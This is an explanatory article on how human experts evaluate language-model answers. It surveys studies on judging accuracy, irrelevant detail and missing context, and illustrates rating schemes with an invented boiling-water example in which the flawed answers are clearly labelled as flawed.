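# How human experts compare answers from language models: judging accuracy, irrelevant detail and missing context

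## What raters are asked to judge

In expert comparison, people who know a subject judge the quality of answers written by one or more language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They often read these answers next to ones that other people have written to the same questions. Developers use the method to choose between versions of a model, and researchers use it to find out whether a model is fit for a particular job, such as answering patients' questions. The practice is recent in health care. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged models' answers, and the earliest dated from 2023.

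### Why people do the judging

Open-ended questions are harder for a computer to mark than multiple-choice ones, because many different answers may be good. For years, researchers worked around this by measuring how much wording the computer's text shared with a single human-written reference answer. According to Reiter's *NLG Evaluation* (2026), two such measures had effectively become standards by 2010, BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries. Reiter argues that this approach no longer works well, since models now sometimes write better than people do. If the model's text may be better than the human text, similarity between the two is a poor measure of the model's quality.

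In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose the better of two answers to questions from Reddit. The expert preferred the answer with the higher ROUGE score in 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Two experts judging the same pair agreed about 80% of the time.

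An answer can be useless even if every statement in it is true. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined systems that answer questions about scholarly papers, and some of the omissions they found left an answer "seemingly plausible but unusable in practice". In one phase of the study, all ten experts raised some form of incompleteness before the researchers prompted them to look for it. To notice an omission, a rater has to know what the answer should contain. Developers increasingly give this task to a second language model, but they need human judgements to check that model against, and Reiter complains that many researchers skip the check.

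### The basic vocabulary

A rater is a person who reads an answer and judges it. A panel is the group of raters whose judgements a study combines. A criterion is one quality they judge, such as accuracy.

One experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) has a mostly typical design. The researchers took 30 questions from a medical forum, had three models answer each one, and recruited five licensed physicians and ten lay people to rate the answers. The physicians scored every answer from 1 to 5 on medical accuracy, completeness, potential harm and two other criteria. A score is a mark on a scale that a rater gives to one answer without comparing it directly with another. The lay raters scored whether they could act on each answer, understand it easily and trust it. The researchers blinded all the raters, which means they hid which model had written each answer, and shuffled the order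 of the three answers to each question.

Xu and colleagues used pairwise comparison, the main alternative to scores, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question. A source's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Their experts preferred answers from GPT-3, a model of that time, to popular Reddit answers in 61.8% of comparisons on average across the seven fields.

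The Reddit answers in that comparison are the human baseline, the human-written answers that a study compares with the model's. A win rate can only be interpreted relative to its baseline. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists scored one human answer of about 55 words and one model answer of about 290. The model's answer got higher median scores for clinical accuracy (3 against 2) and comprehensiveness (5 against 2). The article warns that readers must take the difference in length into account. A physiotherapist writing 290 words might well have scored as high as the model.

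### One question, three faulty answers

When experts explain what is wrong with an answer, they often refer to three criteria. Accuracy is whether the answer's statements are correct. Irrelevant detail is material that does not help the asker with the question, even if it is true. Missing context is absent information that the asker needs to understand the answer or act on it safely.

An invented example shows how an answer can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Someone asks, "I'm going camping in the mountains. How long should I boil stream water before I drink it?" Standard public-health advice is one minute at a rolling boil, or three minutes above about 2,000 metres, where water boils at a lower temperature. Here are three answers.

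- Answer A: "Keep the water at a rolling boil for one minute. Above 2,000 metres thirty seconds will do, because water comes to the boil sooner there."
- Answer B: "Keep the water at a rolling boil for one minute, or for three minutes above 2,000 metres. Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and at sea level it boils at 100 °C. Camping pots come in steel, aluminium and titanium, and many campers enjoy a cup of tea in the evening."
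- Answer C: "One minute at a rolling boil is enough in most places."

Answer A contains a factual error, which is persuasive because the answer gives a reason for it. Answer B is correct, but more than half of it is padding. Answer C is also correct, but it leaves out the longer boiling time needed at high altitude, so a camper at 2,500 metres who relies on it will take the pot off the stove two minutes early.

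Suppose a study asks three raters only whether B or C is better. One picks B because it includes the altitude rule. Another picks C because it is short. The third has never heard of the altitude rule and picks B because it looks thorough. B wins two to one, but the developer cannot tell from that result whether to cut the padding from B or add the exception to C. If the same raters had compared B with A, B might have won by the same margin because A contains an error that could make someone ill, and the tally would not show the difference.

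Xu and colleagues had each expert write a paragraph of justification, which gave reasons that a count of votes would have missed. One expert marked down an answer about blood clots for the false claim that blood thinners break clots down, and also called the passage irrelevant. Another compared two explanations of why people go bald on top of the head and chose the model's, which covered two causes where the human's covered one, but noted that both had missed a major cause, genetics. The experts often disagreed about which answer was better. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the different weight each expert gave to different qualities, and conclude that a single overall score for an answer "is not meaningful".

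That conclusion is a little strong. Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, point out that nobody can list in advance every quality that matters, so an overall judgement may catch something the criteria left out. They collected both overall judgements and ratings on specific criteria. The invented case also supports collecting both, because an overall verdict does little harm as long as raters give their reasons.

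The three faults occur together in practice. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four models on questions from people whose partners stalk or harass them through phones and online accounts. In eight answers about spyware on a phone, one model recommended a VPN, which encrypts internet traffic but does nothing about spyware. Critical safety warnings were missing from 60% of the answers. Some of the 114 survivors of such abuse whom the researchers surveyed found the answers "overwhelmingly long", which may or may not have been because of irrelevant detail.

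Raters need to know who is asking before they can judge whether an answer has irrelevant detail or missing context, though accuracy is more or less the same for every asker. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor and a patient who both ask how to recognise that one kind of lymphoma has turned into a more aggressive kind. A dense answer that covers symptoms and imaging protocols suits the doctor, but the patient lacks the concepts needed to understand it.

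Published studies group these criteria somewhat differently. Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria in the 71 health studies they reviewed under six headings: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Missing context falls partly under completeness and partly under safety, where just one study checked whether answers gave appropriate warnings. The review breaks the six headings into 17 narrower criteria. None of them treats irrelevant detail as a fault, and one, "detail inclusion", rewards depth, so Answer B could score nearly full marks on criteria like these. Studies also defined the same label differently. The review placed "usefulness" under relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on each study's definition, and five studies gave no definitions at all.

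### The decisions in order

Yang and colleagues describe each study by what it evaluated, who did the evaluating and how. A fuller list has seven decisions, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. Criteria: which qualities the raters judge, and what counts as a fault on each.
2. Raters: who knows enough to see that thirty seconds is wrong in Answer A.
3. Design: scores or pairwise comparisons, how many questions, in what order, and what the raters know about who wrote each answer.
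4. Human baseline: whether to include human answers and, if so, who writes them, with how much time and at what length.
5. Agreement: how to measure whether different raters give the same judgement of the same answer.
6. Inference: how far the result holds beyond these particular raters and questions.
7. Reporting: what readers need in order to check the result or repeat the study.

The order matters because early mistakes are hard to fix later. If the instructions don't make clear whether Answer C is inaccurate or only incomplete, raters will disagree about it, and a measure of agreement will show the disagreement but not that the wording caused it. Panels are also small, with five people or fewer in most of the health studies, so one rater's own interpretation of a criterion can change the result.

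### Preferred, good enough, helpful

Researchers may use a study to claim that raters prefer one answer to another, that an answer meets some standard, or that an answer helps the person who reads it. Writers easily shift from one claim to another, though each needs different evidence.

Raters can prefer an answer that doesn't meet a standard, as the data of Kamoda and colleagues show. For each of 300 questions, crowdworkers who had passed a screening compared two answers from the May 2023 version of ChatGPT with two from Reddit. They preferred a ChatGPT answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also scored every answer for overall acceptability from 0 to 3. Only 54.5% of the ChatGPT answers in the style they liked better got the top score. The most popular Reddit answers were weak, averaging 1.38. An acceptable answer can also lose a comparison when the other answer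 is acceptable too.

Meeting an easy standard proves little. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* covers 110 answers that five public chatbots gave in May 2026 to questions about vascular disease and surgery. Of these, 107 got the maximum score for agreement with medical guidelines. Given so many top scores, the article concludes that its findings establish neither clinical sufficiency nor safety for patients who make decisions unsupervised.

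Expert ratings directly show which answer the experts prefer and, if the experts are competent, give evidence of how well an answer meets a written standard. Experts can only predict whether an answer will help, because that depends on what the reader goes on to understand and do. *Evaluating NLG systems* (2023), an introductory essay on evaluating computer-written text, gives the usual names for the two kinds of study: intrinsic evaluation assesses the output in isolation, and extrinsic evaluation assesses its effect on what comes afterwards.

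Such predictions can be poor. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, showed 126 users pairs of step-by-step plans for solving maths and trivia questions and asked which plan would help more. Each user then worked through one of the two plans, assigned at random. The plan most users preferred led to faster and more accurate solutions in 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, close to chance. Some flaws appeared only when users followed the plans. For a question about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton, users liked a plan with the instruction to look for the "biggest box office hit", but five of them went to the wrong page because of that phrase. These were ordinary users judging plans for themselves, so the result applies to experts only by analogy. GPT-4o predicted slightly better than the users did, which suggests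 that a judge with no stake in the task may have some advantage.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that models identified medical conditions far better on their own than members of the public did with a model's help. Three models from 2024 each read ten descriptions of a patient's symptoms and named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public either to consult one of the models about the same cases or to use whatever source they normally would. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better. Part of the gap arose because users often didn't tell the model all the symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations,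 but many users left it out of their final answer. A panel scoring the models' replies for accuracy could not have detected that omission.

Results were better with a more recent system and trained readers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, read a model's answer with its cited sources, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the model wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the model, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. An expert panel could have marked those model answers as inaccurate without learning how often physicians would follow them.

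Researchers who build language systems often leave out this last step. *SPHERE* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate systems that people and AI use together, found extrinsic evaluation in 10 of 18 papers from language processing, compared with 20 of 21 from human–computer interaction. For the boiling-water question, researchers could simply give Answer B to some campers and Answer C to others, and time how long they boil the water.

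## Writing criteria for accuracy, irrelevant detail and missing context

A rater who sees only the word "completeness" above a five-point scale has to decide what it means. One rater may mark an answer down for leaving out a warning, and another only for ignoring part of the question. For two people to read an instruction the same way, it needs a clear question, a description of what counts as a fault, a meaning for each point on the scale and an example or two of borderline cases.

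Researchers usually have to revise their rating criteria after a first draft. For *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), Singhal, Azizi and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the USA and India, then wrote items for rating answers from Med-PaLM, a Google model for medical questions. Three clinicians tested the items on 25 answers from each of the study's question sets. The researchers added example ratings and revised the instructions until the clinicians gave similar ratings.

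A smaller study can use a shorter trial. In *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (Hang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the physician and the nurse who rated the chatbot answers practised on ten answers first. After a trial like this, it is worth finding out why the raters differed. If they disagree about the facts, they need a reference to consult. If they agree about the facts but give different marks, the wording of the criteria probably needs another draft.

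### Accuracy

The most obvious fault is a false statement, such as the thirty seconds in Answer A. Statements that a rater cannot check are harder to judge. *RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared answers that models wrote from retrieved documents with answers that people wrote. It told raters to treat information as untrue if its truth was hard to determine. This rule keeps a confident invention from winning, but it also penalizes an answer for a true statement that the rater doesn't know. A rater who had never heard of the altitude rule for boiling water would have to reject it as untrue, and would then prefer Answer C, which lacks it. It is better to let expert raters look things up and to offer them a "cannot tell" option. If they use that option often, the panel lacks the knowledge for the job.

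A statement can also be inaccurate because it claims too much or sounds too certain. "Boiling makes stream water safe" claims too much, because boiling kills germs but does not remove chemical pollution. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), specialists in high-temperature superconductivity, an unsolved problem in physics, wrote 67 questions about their field and graded the answers that six systems gave in December 2024. They repeatedly saw speculation presented as accepted consensus, usually in an authoritative tone. A rater who checks only whether physicists have proposed each idea could pass such an answer. The instruction should therefore tell raters to mark a claim as inaccurate if it is stated with more certainty than the evidence allows.

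A choice between true and false doesn't work well for contested questions. Singhal and colleagues gave raters three options: the answer agrees with the scientific consensus, it opposes the consensus, or no clear consensus exists. Guo and colleagues graded balance separately, based on whether an answer alerted the reader to competing views. Han and colleagues told raters to count conflicting information as untrue if the answer did not reconcile it. In one of their training examples, on whether the text encoding UTF-16 is harmful, an answer that explains both sides is preferred to one that only strings together contradictory verdicts.

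An answer can also create false balance by presenting a view that experts have abandoned as if they still held it. Some of the systems that Guo and colleagues tested cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in certain superconductors but omitted later work that had revised it. For a contested question, researchers should write down beforehand which positions experts still hold and which they have abandoned. Otherwise, raters will disagree about whether to reward or penalise an answer for including an old view.

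Errors also differ in severity, so counting them can be a poor way to judge how harmful answers might be. Singhal and colleagues collected answers from clinicians, Med-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, the general model on which they had built Med-PaLM, to 140 medical questions. Other clinicians rated the answers, with one rater per answer. They found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers and 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's, a difference of about four answers. Yet they thought that 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, compared with 5.9% of Med-PaLM's. Omissions may explain much of this gap, since Flan-PaLM left out important information in 47.6% of its answers and Med-PaLM in 15.3%. The raters could report this pattern because they rated incorrect content, missing content, the severity of possible harm (from none to death) and its likelihood separately.

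Criteria for accuracy differ in how much weight they give a serious error. If accuracy is the share of sentences that are true, an answer with ten correct sentences and one that recommends a fatal dose scores 91%. Han and colleagues went to the other extreme and had raters prefer an answer with no untrue information to an answer with any, which treats a wrong publication date the same as a wrong dose.

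A threshold for seriousness avoids both results. An error is serious if acting on it could harm the reader, or if it gives the wrong answer to the main question. One serious error puts an answer in the lowest category for accuracy, even if the rest is correct, while minor errors lower the rating less. The weakness of this rule is that raters will disagree about which errors are serious. Singhal and colleagues note that physicians vary substantially in how severe they judge a harm to be, even when they know the circumstances. Raters should therefore copy out the incorrect statement and say what could go wrong, so that somebody else can check the judgement.

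### Irrelevant detail

Length is easier to measure than relevance, but it is not a reliable substitute. A 400-word answer about treating stream water may need every sentence if the asker wants to choose between boiling, filters and tablets. In that answer, the eight-word sentence "Camping pots come in steel, aluminium and titanium" would be a digression.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) scores conciseness separately from relevance. It measures conciseness by lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammar, which a computer can calculate. The sentence about camping pots scores very well because six of its eight words carry content, compared with only about half of the words in Answer C. Lexical density can therefore identify wordy phrasing, but it can't show whether the asker needed the sentence.

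A better test for human raters is to imagine the answer without a given sentence and ask whether the person who asked would lose anything that helps them understand the answer or act on it. Experts in a study by Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) worked in a similar way, highlighting faulty passages in answers from Reddit and GPT-4 and giving a reason for each. In a Reddit answer about why people avoid discussing their wages, one expert marked a passage with the comment "This does not contribute to the answer." Unlike a low mark for relevance, highlighting shows researchers exactly what a rater found needless.

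The deletion test still leaves hard cases. "Water boils at a lower temperature up there" doesn't tell a camper what to do, but it explains why the water needs longer, and a camper who understands the reason may be more likely to remember the rule. Answer B gives the boiling point at sea level but never connects it to altitude. I would count background as relevant only if the answer ties it to the question, but it is more important that all raters use the same standard than which standard they use.

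Relevance depends on who is asking, so raters need a description of the asker next to the question, even if it is only "a hiker with no scientific training". Guo and colleagues tested, among other systems, NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies. The specialists sometimes found that it presented competing viewpoints to excess, though they thought this could alert students to how unsettled the field is.

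The instruction should also have a line on repetition, because a relevant sentence can be useless when repeated. Guo and colleagues use a single grade for succinctness that covers brevity, clarity, rambling and repetition, so a developer can't tell from a low grade which of them to fix.

### Missing context

Omissions are harder to judge than errors because each rater has to imagine the complete answer, and two experts may imagine different ones. They are still worth checking for because they are common. Sachdeva and colleagues studied 698 questions in seven fields and found that answers from both people and GPT-4 scored high on factuality and relevance but low on completeness. Hang and colleagues tested three chatbots in July 2026 on questions about oesophageal cancer. Of the 90 answers, 8 lacked crucial information and 6 contained factual inaccuracies.

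Raters disagree about omissions even when they have the source in front of them. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers a news article, a question about it and an answer. Five workers judged each answer, choosing one of four labels: complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing all information. They also listed the sentences from the article that the answer should have used, and explained their choice in writing. When the researchers reduced the labels to complete or not complete, kappa was 0.328, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On one set of answers, one worker labelled 69% complete and another labelled 43% complete.

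The written explanations show the source of some of the disagreement. Several workers noticed the same omission, a passage about sherpas who might not return, but some rated it "minor" and others "major". In another case, the workers applied different criteria. An answer about an election in Thailand attributed a candidate's own worries to foreign powers. One worker called the answer complete, and another chose "missing minor" because of the false attribution, although that is a fault of accuracy. Telling raters to record each fault under only one criterion can prevent this confusion.

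If a list of required points is written before anyone reads the answers, all the raters have the same picture of a complete answer. The list for the boiling question has two points: one minute at a rolling boil, and three minutes above 2,000 metres. Raters mark each point as covered, wrong or missing. The share of points covered is the answer's recall, a term from information retrieval. Answer B's recall is two out of two. Answers A and C each score one out of two, because A gets the other point wrong and C leaves it out. Precision, the matching measure for irrelevant detail, is the share of the answer's statements that help the asker. Only one of Answer B's three sentences does. Both measures are especially useful for long research reports, because raters can check a report point by point instead of holding all of it in mind.

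Lists of expected points have problems too. For a question about the evidence for one theory of superconductivity, the specialists working with Guo and colleagues listed ten points that a comprehensive answer should include. Even the best answers covered only a few. But the researchers had also told the systems to answer concisely, and it is hard to say how many of the ten points a concise answer should include. A list should separate essential points, without which the asker could be misled or come to harm, from optional ones. Singhal and colleagues made a similar distinction at the rating stage by asking raters whether missing content was of great or little clinical importance.

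Published guidelines can supply the points that an answer must include. Hang and colleagues counted information as crucial if guidelines recommended it and patients needed it for understanding or safety. One chatbot, for example, failed to mention that people at high risk should consider endoscopic screening even if they have no symptoms. Guidelines go out of date, however. The raters used guidelines from 2011 to 2023, so an answer could have left out a newer treatment without losing marks.

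Standards for a complete answer also vary from place to place. An answer that does not recommend a scan may be incomplete in a large hospital but sensible in a clinic without a scanner. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a comparison conducted in Kenya, separately rates the omission of critical information and how well an answer accounts for local culture and resources.

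The people who write a list of points will also forget some. It helps if two of them draft the list independently, and if raters can propose a new point when an answer contains something valuable that is missing from the list. The researchers then have to check every answer for the new point, or only the answer that prompted it will get credit.

### One-sided and two-sided scales

A one-sided scale runs from worst to best, like the 1 to 5 completeness scale that physicians used in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. It works well for rating a single fault, as long as each number has a description. Without descriptions, one rater may use a 3 to mean "one important omission" while another uses it to mean "average".

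Wadhwa and colleagues tested how much such descriptions help. After reading 20 of the crowdworkers' judgements, they wrote a rubric for converting labels and explanations into marks out of 100. The rubric deducted between 5 and 30 marks for minor omissions. It deducted at least 40 for a major omission, and more than 50 if the answer gave less than half of the correct information. An answer with nothing correct and only marginally relevant material lost 70, and one that missed everything in the article lost all 100.

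Three experts used the rubric to convert 145 of the workers' judgements into scores. Pairs of experts differed by only 4 to 6 marks on average for judgements labelled "missing minor", but by 13 to 22 for "missing major". GPT-4, doing the same task, came within 8.1 marks of the experts' average with the rubric and 12.9 without it. The conversion did not increase agreement among the original workers, whose average correlation was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. A scale with written descriptions can help people give similar scores for the same reasons, but it cannot settle what an answer should have contained. Wadhwa and colleagues did not want to remove the workers' disagreement, because they regard much of it as genuine.

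A two-sided scale runs from "not enough" through "sufficient" to "too much", with the best mark in the middle. It suits the overall amount of detail because it shows a developer whether to add or cut. Researchers should report how many raters chose each option, because an average can mislead. If five raters choose "not enough" and five choose "too much", the average is "sufficient", which none of them chose. A single rating also can't record that an answer has both faults. Without its altitude rule, for example, Answer B would have too much detail about pots and not enough about boiling.

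The table below gives a draft set of instructions that keeps these judgements apart.

| Criterion | Question for the rater | What counts as a fault | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is any statement false, or more certain than the evidence allows? | Copy out the statement. It is serious if acting on it could cause harm, or if it gets the main answer wrong. | No errors; minor errors only; at least one serious error; cannot tell |
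| Irrelevant detail | Which sentences could this asker do without? | Repetition, and background that the answer does not tie to the question. Length alone is not a fault. | None; some; more than half of the answer |
| Missing context | Which required points are missing? | A point the answer gets wrong belongs under accuracy. | None; optional points only; at least one essential point |
| Amount of detail | Is the amount right for this asker? | Judge the answer as a whole. | Not enough; sufficient; too much |

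On these scales, only boiling answer A gets the worst mark on accuracy, only B on irrelevant detail and only C on missing context.

### How published schemes treat the three answers

The items that Singhal and colleagues wrote would produce a similar profile, except that one item covers both incorrect and inappropriate content, as content that the answer should not contain. A rater could tick that item for the thirty seconds in Answer A or for the camping pots in Answer B, and the total would not show which.

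For *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), Hosseini, Sin and colleagues asked three doctors to improve the Med-PaLM scheme. The doctors suggested merging "unnecessary additional content" and "missing important content" into one criterion, efficiency. In the final wording, raters choose the answer that gives accurate knowledge "without omitting important relevant facts or including extraneous information". This shortens the form, but raters have no clear choice when one answer includes extraneous information and the other omits an important fact. Hosseini and colleagues also had two models judge pairs of answers in both orders. Reversing the order changed the verdicts most often on efficiency and correctness. Ambiguous wording may partly explain this, although the correctness criterion has no such obvious flaw.

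Han and colleagues wanted a single verdict on each pair, so they gave raters rules in order of priority:

1. If one answer is entirely true and the other contains something untrue, prefer the true one.
2. If both contain something untrue, prefer the one with less of it.
3. If both are entirely true, prefer the one with more true or helpful information.
4. If the answers seem equally good or are too hard to separate, choose "Not sure".

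Three raters judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. Across 700 questions, they preferred the human-written answer in 59.1% of cases and GPT-4's in 29.9%, and the rest were ties.

Under these rules, the order from best to worst is B, C, A. Answer A comes last because of its error. Answer B ranks above Answer C because it contains more helpful information and the rules don't penalize its padding. But this order depends on a relaxed reading of the definitions. Han and colleagues define truthful information as information that is also helpful, so a strict rater might not count the detail about camping pots as truthful. Answer B would then rank below C, and perhaps even below A.

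Sachdeva and colleagues calculated scores from the passages their experts had highlighted. For each criterion, an answer's score is 1 minus the share of its sentences that are faulty. The table applies this to the three answers, counting each fault once. It leaves out the marks Sachdeva and colleagues gave for references and for the expert's overall preference.

| Answer | Accuracy | Relevance | Completeness | Total | Rank by total | Rank under the rules of Han and colleagues |
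|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false altitude rule) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1 | 3 |
| B (padding) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 2 | 1 |
| C (no altitude rule) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 3 | 2 |

Answer A moves from last place to first, although it tells campers to boil their water for a sixth of the time they need. It loses less for one false sentence out of two than Answer B loses for two needless sentences out of three. Such short answers exaggerate the effect, but in an answer of twenty sentences a single dangerous error would lower the score by only 0.05. Filler can also raise the score. If Answer C added "Let the water cool before you drink it", only half of its sentences would be faulty, and its total would rise to 2.50, level with A, even though the altitude rule would still be missing.

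## How the criteria combine into an overall verdict

In many studies, raters give only an overall judgement, so each rater decides how much an error matters compared with an omission or a digression. Researchers can study these decisions by collecting criterion ratings and an overall rating for the same answers, then calculating how well the criterion ratings predict the overall one. They can also deliberately add a fault to an answer and measure how much the overall rating drops. Accuracy has the most influence on the overall rating in some studies, but in others raters prefer a long answer with serious errors to a short correct one.

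### Weights for each criterion

Kamoda and colleagues worked out how much each criterion counted in ratings of 1,200 answers, four to each of their 300 questions. Three crowdworkers rated every answer on four scales:

- factuality, from 0 (not accurate) to 3 (accurate)
- amount of information, from -1 (not enough) through 0 (sufficient) to 1 (too much)
- formality, from -1 (too casual) through 0 to 1 (too formal)
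- acceptability, the overall verdict, from 0 to 3

The researchers converted each criterion rating into a distance from the ideal, where 0 is ideal and 1 is as bad as the scale allows. They then used linear regression, a standard method for finding the weights that best predict an outcome. The result was this formula:

predicted acceptability = 3 - 2.048 × (3 - factuality)/3 - 0.739 × |amount of information| - 0.335 × |formality|

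The vertical bars mean the sign doesn't matter, so "too much" and "not enough" both lower the predicted verdict by 0.739. Kamoda and colleagues fitted the weights to 80% of the data. On the other 20%, the predictions correlated at 0.853 with the raters' verdicts, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

If an answer is rated 2 out of 3 for factuality, "too much" for amount of information and ideal for formality, its predicted verdict is 3 - 2.048/3 - 0.739, or about 1.58 out of 3.

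Kamoda and colleagues conclude that factuality matters most, with almost three times the weight of amount of information. That ratio compares the full range of each scale. An answer loses 2.05 points if its factuality falls from 3 to 0, but only 0.68 for a single step down, slightly less than the 0.74 it loses for giving too much information.

If the three answers about boiling stream water all have ideal formality, Answer B (padded) and Answer C (missing the altitude rule) both score 2.26, because the formula treats excess and shortage alike. Answer A's score depends on how a rater marks its one false sentence. A rater who considers the answer "mostly accurate" gives it 2 for factuality, which puts it first with 2.32. A rater who thinks about the camper at 2,500 metres might give it 1, which puts it last with 1.63.

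The printed formula has the labels for factuality and formality swapped. It therefore subtracts 3 from the formality rating, which never goes above 1 on these scales. It also penalises the factuality rating for being far from 0, so the most accurate answers would get the largest penalty. The version above corrects the swap and fits the scales and the article's conclusions, so anyone who reuses the weights should use it.

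Treating too much and too little information as equally bad is an assumption, and the data give some reason to doubt it. Kamoda and colleagues also fitted a decision tree, which predicts the verdict by repeatedly splitting the ratings into groups. The tree split off answers rated "not enough" information but never those rated "too much". A rough calculation from the tree's counts puts average acceptability, among ratings with full marks for factuality, at about 1.7 when the rater chose "not enough" and 2.7 otherwise. This gap of about one point is larger than the formula's weight of 0.74, although differences in formality may explain part of it.

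The researchers had asked ChatGPT for answers of 75 to 100 words, which left little room for padding, and the Reddit answers tended to have too little information. The result therefore doesn't show that raters forgive padding. A study of long answers from a current model might find a larger penalty for excess.

The same counts suggest that raters are stricter about accuracy than the deduction for one step implies. Crowdworkers gave full marks for acceptability to 61% of the answers they scored 3 for factuality, but to only 10% of those they scored 2. A straight-line formula can't represent a rater who refuses full marks to any answer with an error.

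The main limitation is that each crowdworker gave all four ratings on one form. The weights therefore show how closely a rater's overall opinion follows their own judgment of the facts, and that judgment may be wrong. The crowdworkers agreed with one another less about factuality than about any other rating. To measure how much an actual error lowers the overall rating, researchers need answers whose errors they already know.

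### Planted errors and short answers

Wu and Aji (2025) created such answers for *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge. Some versions had no errors, and others had one minor factual error, several minor ones, several major ones, or mistakes in spelling or grammar. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji checked all the answers by hand and edited those that didn't fit their intended type.

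For a question about coping with stress, the answer with minor errors recommends sleeping for ten hours and meditating with a professional called John Zen, who doesn't exist. The answer with major errors recommends drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of yoga and playing the flute.

Raters saw two versions side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie. The 377 crowdworkers judged every pair in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons in all. Twenty people Wu and Aji call experts judged a sample of 200. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and had attended two tutorials on the task, but they were not specialists in the questions' subjects.

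Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each version started at 1000 points and gained points by winning comparisons. A version rated d points above another is expected to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400)) of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected share of 64%.

| Version of the answer | Approximate length | Crowdworkers | Experts |
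|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| No errors | 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowdworkers rated every long version in the table higher than the short correct one, even the version with several major errors. That version's 55-point lead means they should prefer it to the short answer in about 58% of comparisons. They also rated it slightly higher than a factually correct long answer with many grammatical mistakes (1015).

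The experts were less forgiving of errors, though they still put the long answer with one minor error above the short correct answer. They rated the long answer with several minor errors about the same as the short one, and the long answer with several major errors much worse. A version could appear in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons, so these gaps are uncertain. Preferring the long answer with one minor error may also be reasonable, because a reader may get more from 100 words of advice with one invented name than from 50 words that are entirely correct.

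These results conflict with a simple reading of the weights that Kamoda and colleagues found. If accuracy matters most, an answer with several major errors should lose, as it did with the experts. The crowdworkers' verdicts would make sense if they didn't notice the errors or didn't care about them, but we can't tell which from an overall choice.

### Clinicians who gave both kinds of judgement

In a much larger study, *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate models' answers to medical questions. In 26,804 blinded comparisons, more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made an overall choice between two answers, drawn from 13 models. They also scored answers from -2 to 2 on criteria that included accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for problems that could mislead or endanger a patient.

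The researchers had complete data for checking a clinician's choice against the same clinician's scores in 5,168 comparisons. They calculated two rates for each criterion. The contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one. The non-informativeness rate is the share in which it scored lower or the same, so the difference between the two rates is the share of ties. For accuracy, the contradiction rate was 2.1% and the non-informativeness rate was 39.0%. For harmlessness, they were 4.0% and 46.0%.

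| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Scores tied | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, partly because so many choices carry no positive safety signal. The table supports a milder conclusion. When a clinician gave the two answers different scores for accuracy, the preferred answer had the higher score 97% of the time. For harmlessness, the figure is 93%. Most of the "non-informative" choices were ties, so the criterion could not have decided them. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of these criteria, so either something else decided the choice or the difference was too small to show on a five-point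 scale. A tie also doesn't mean the preferred answer is safe, because both answers may be equally harmful.

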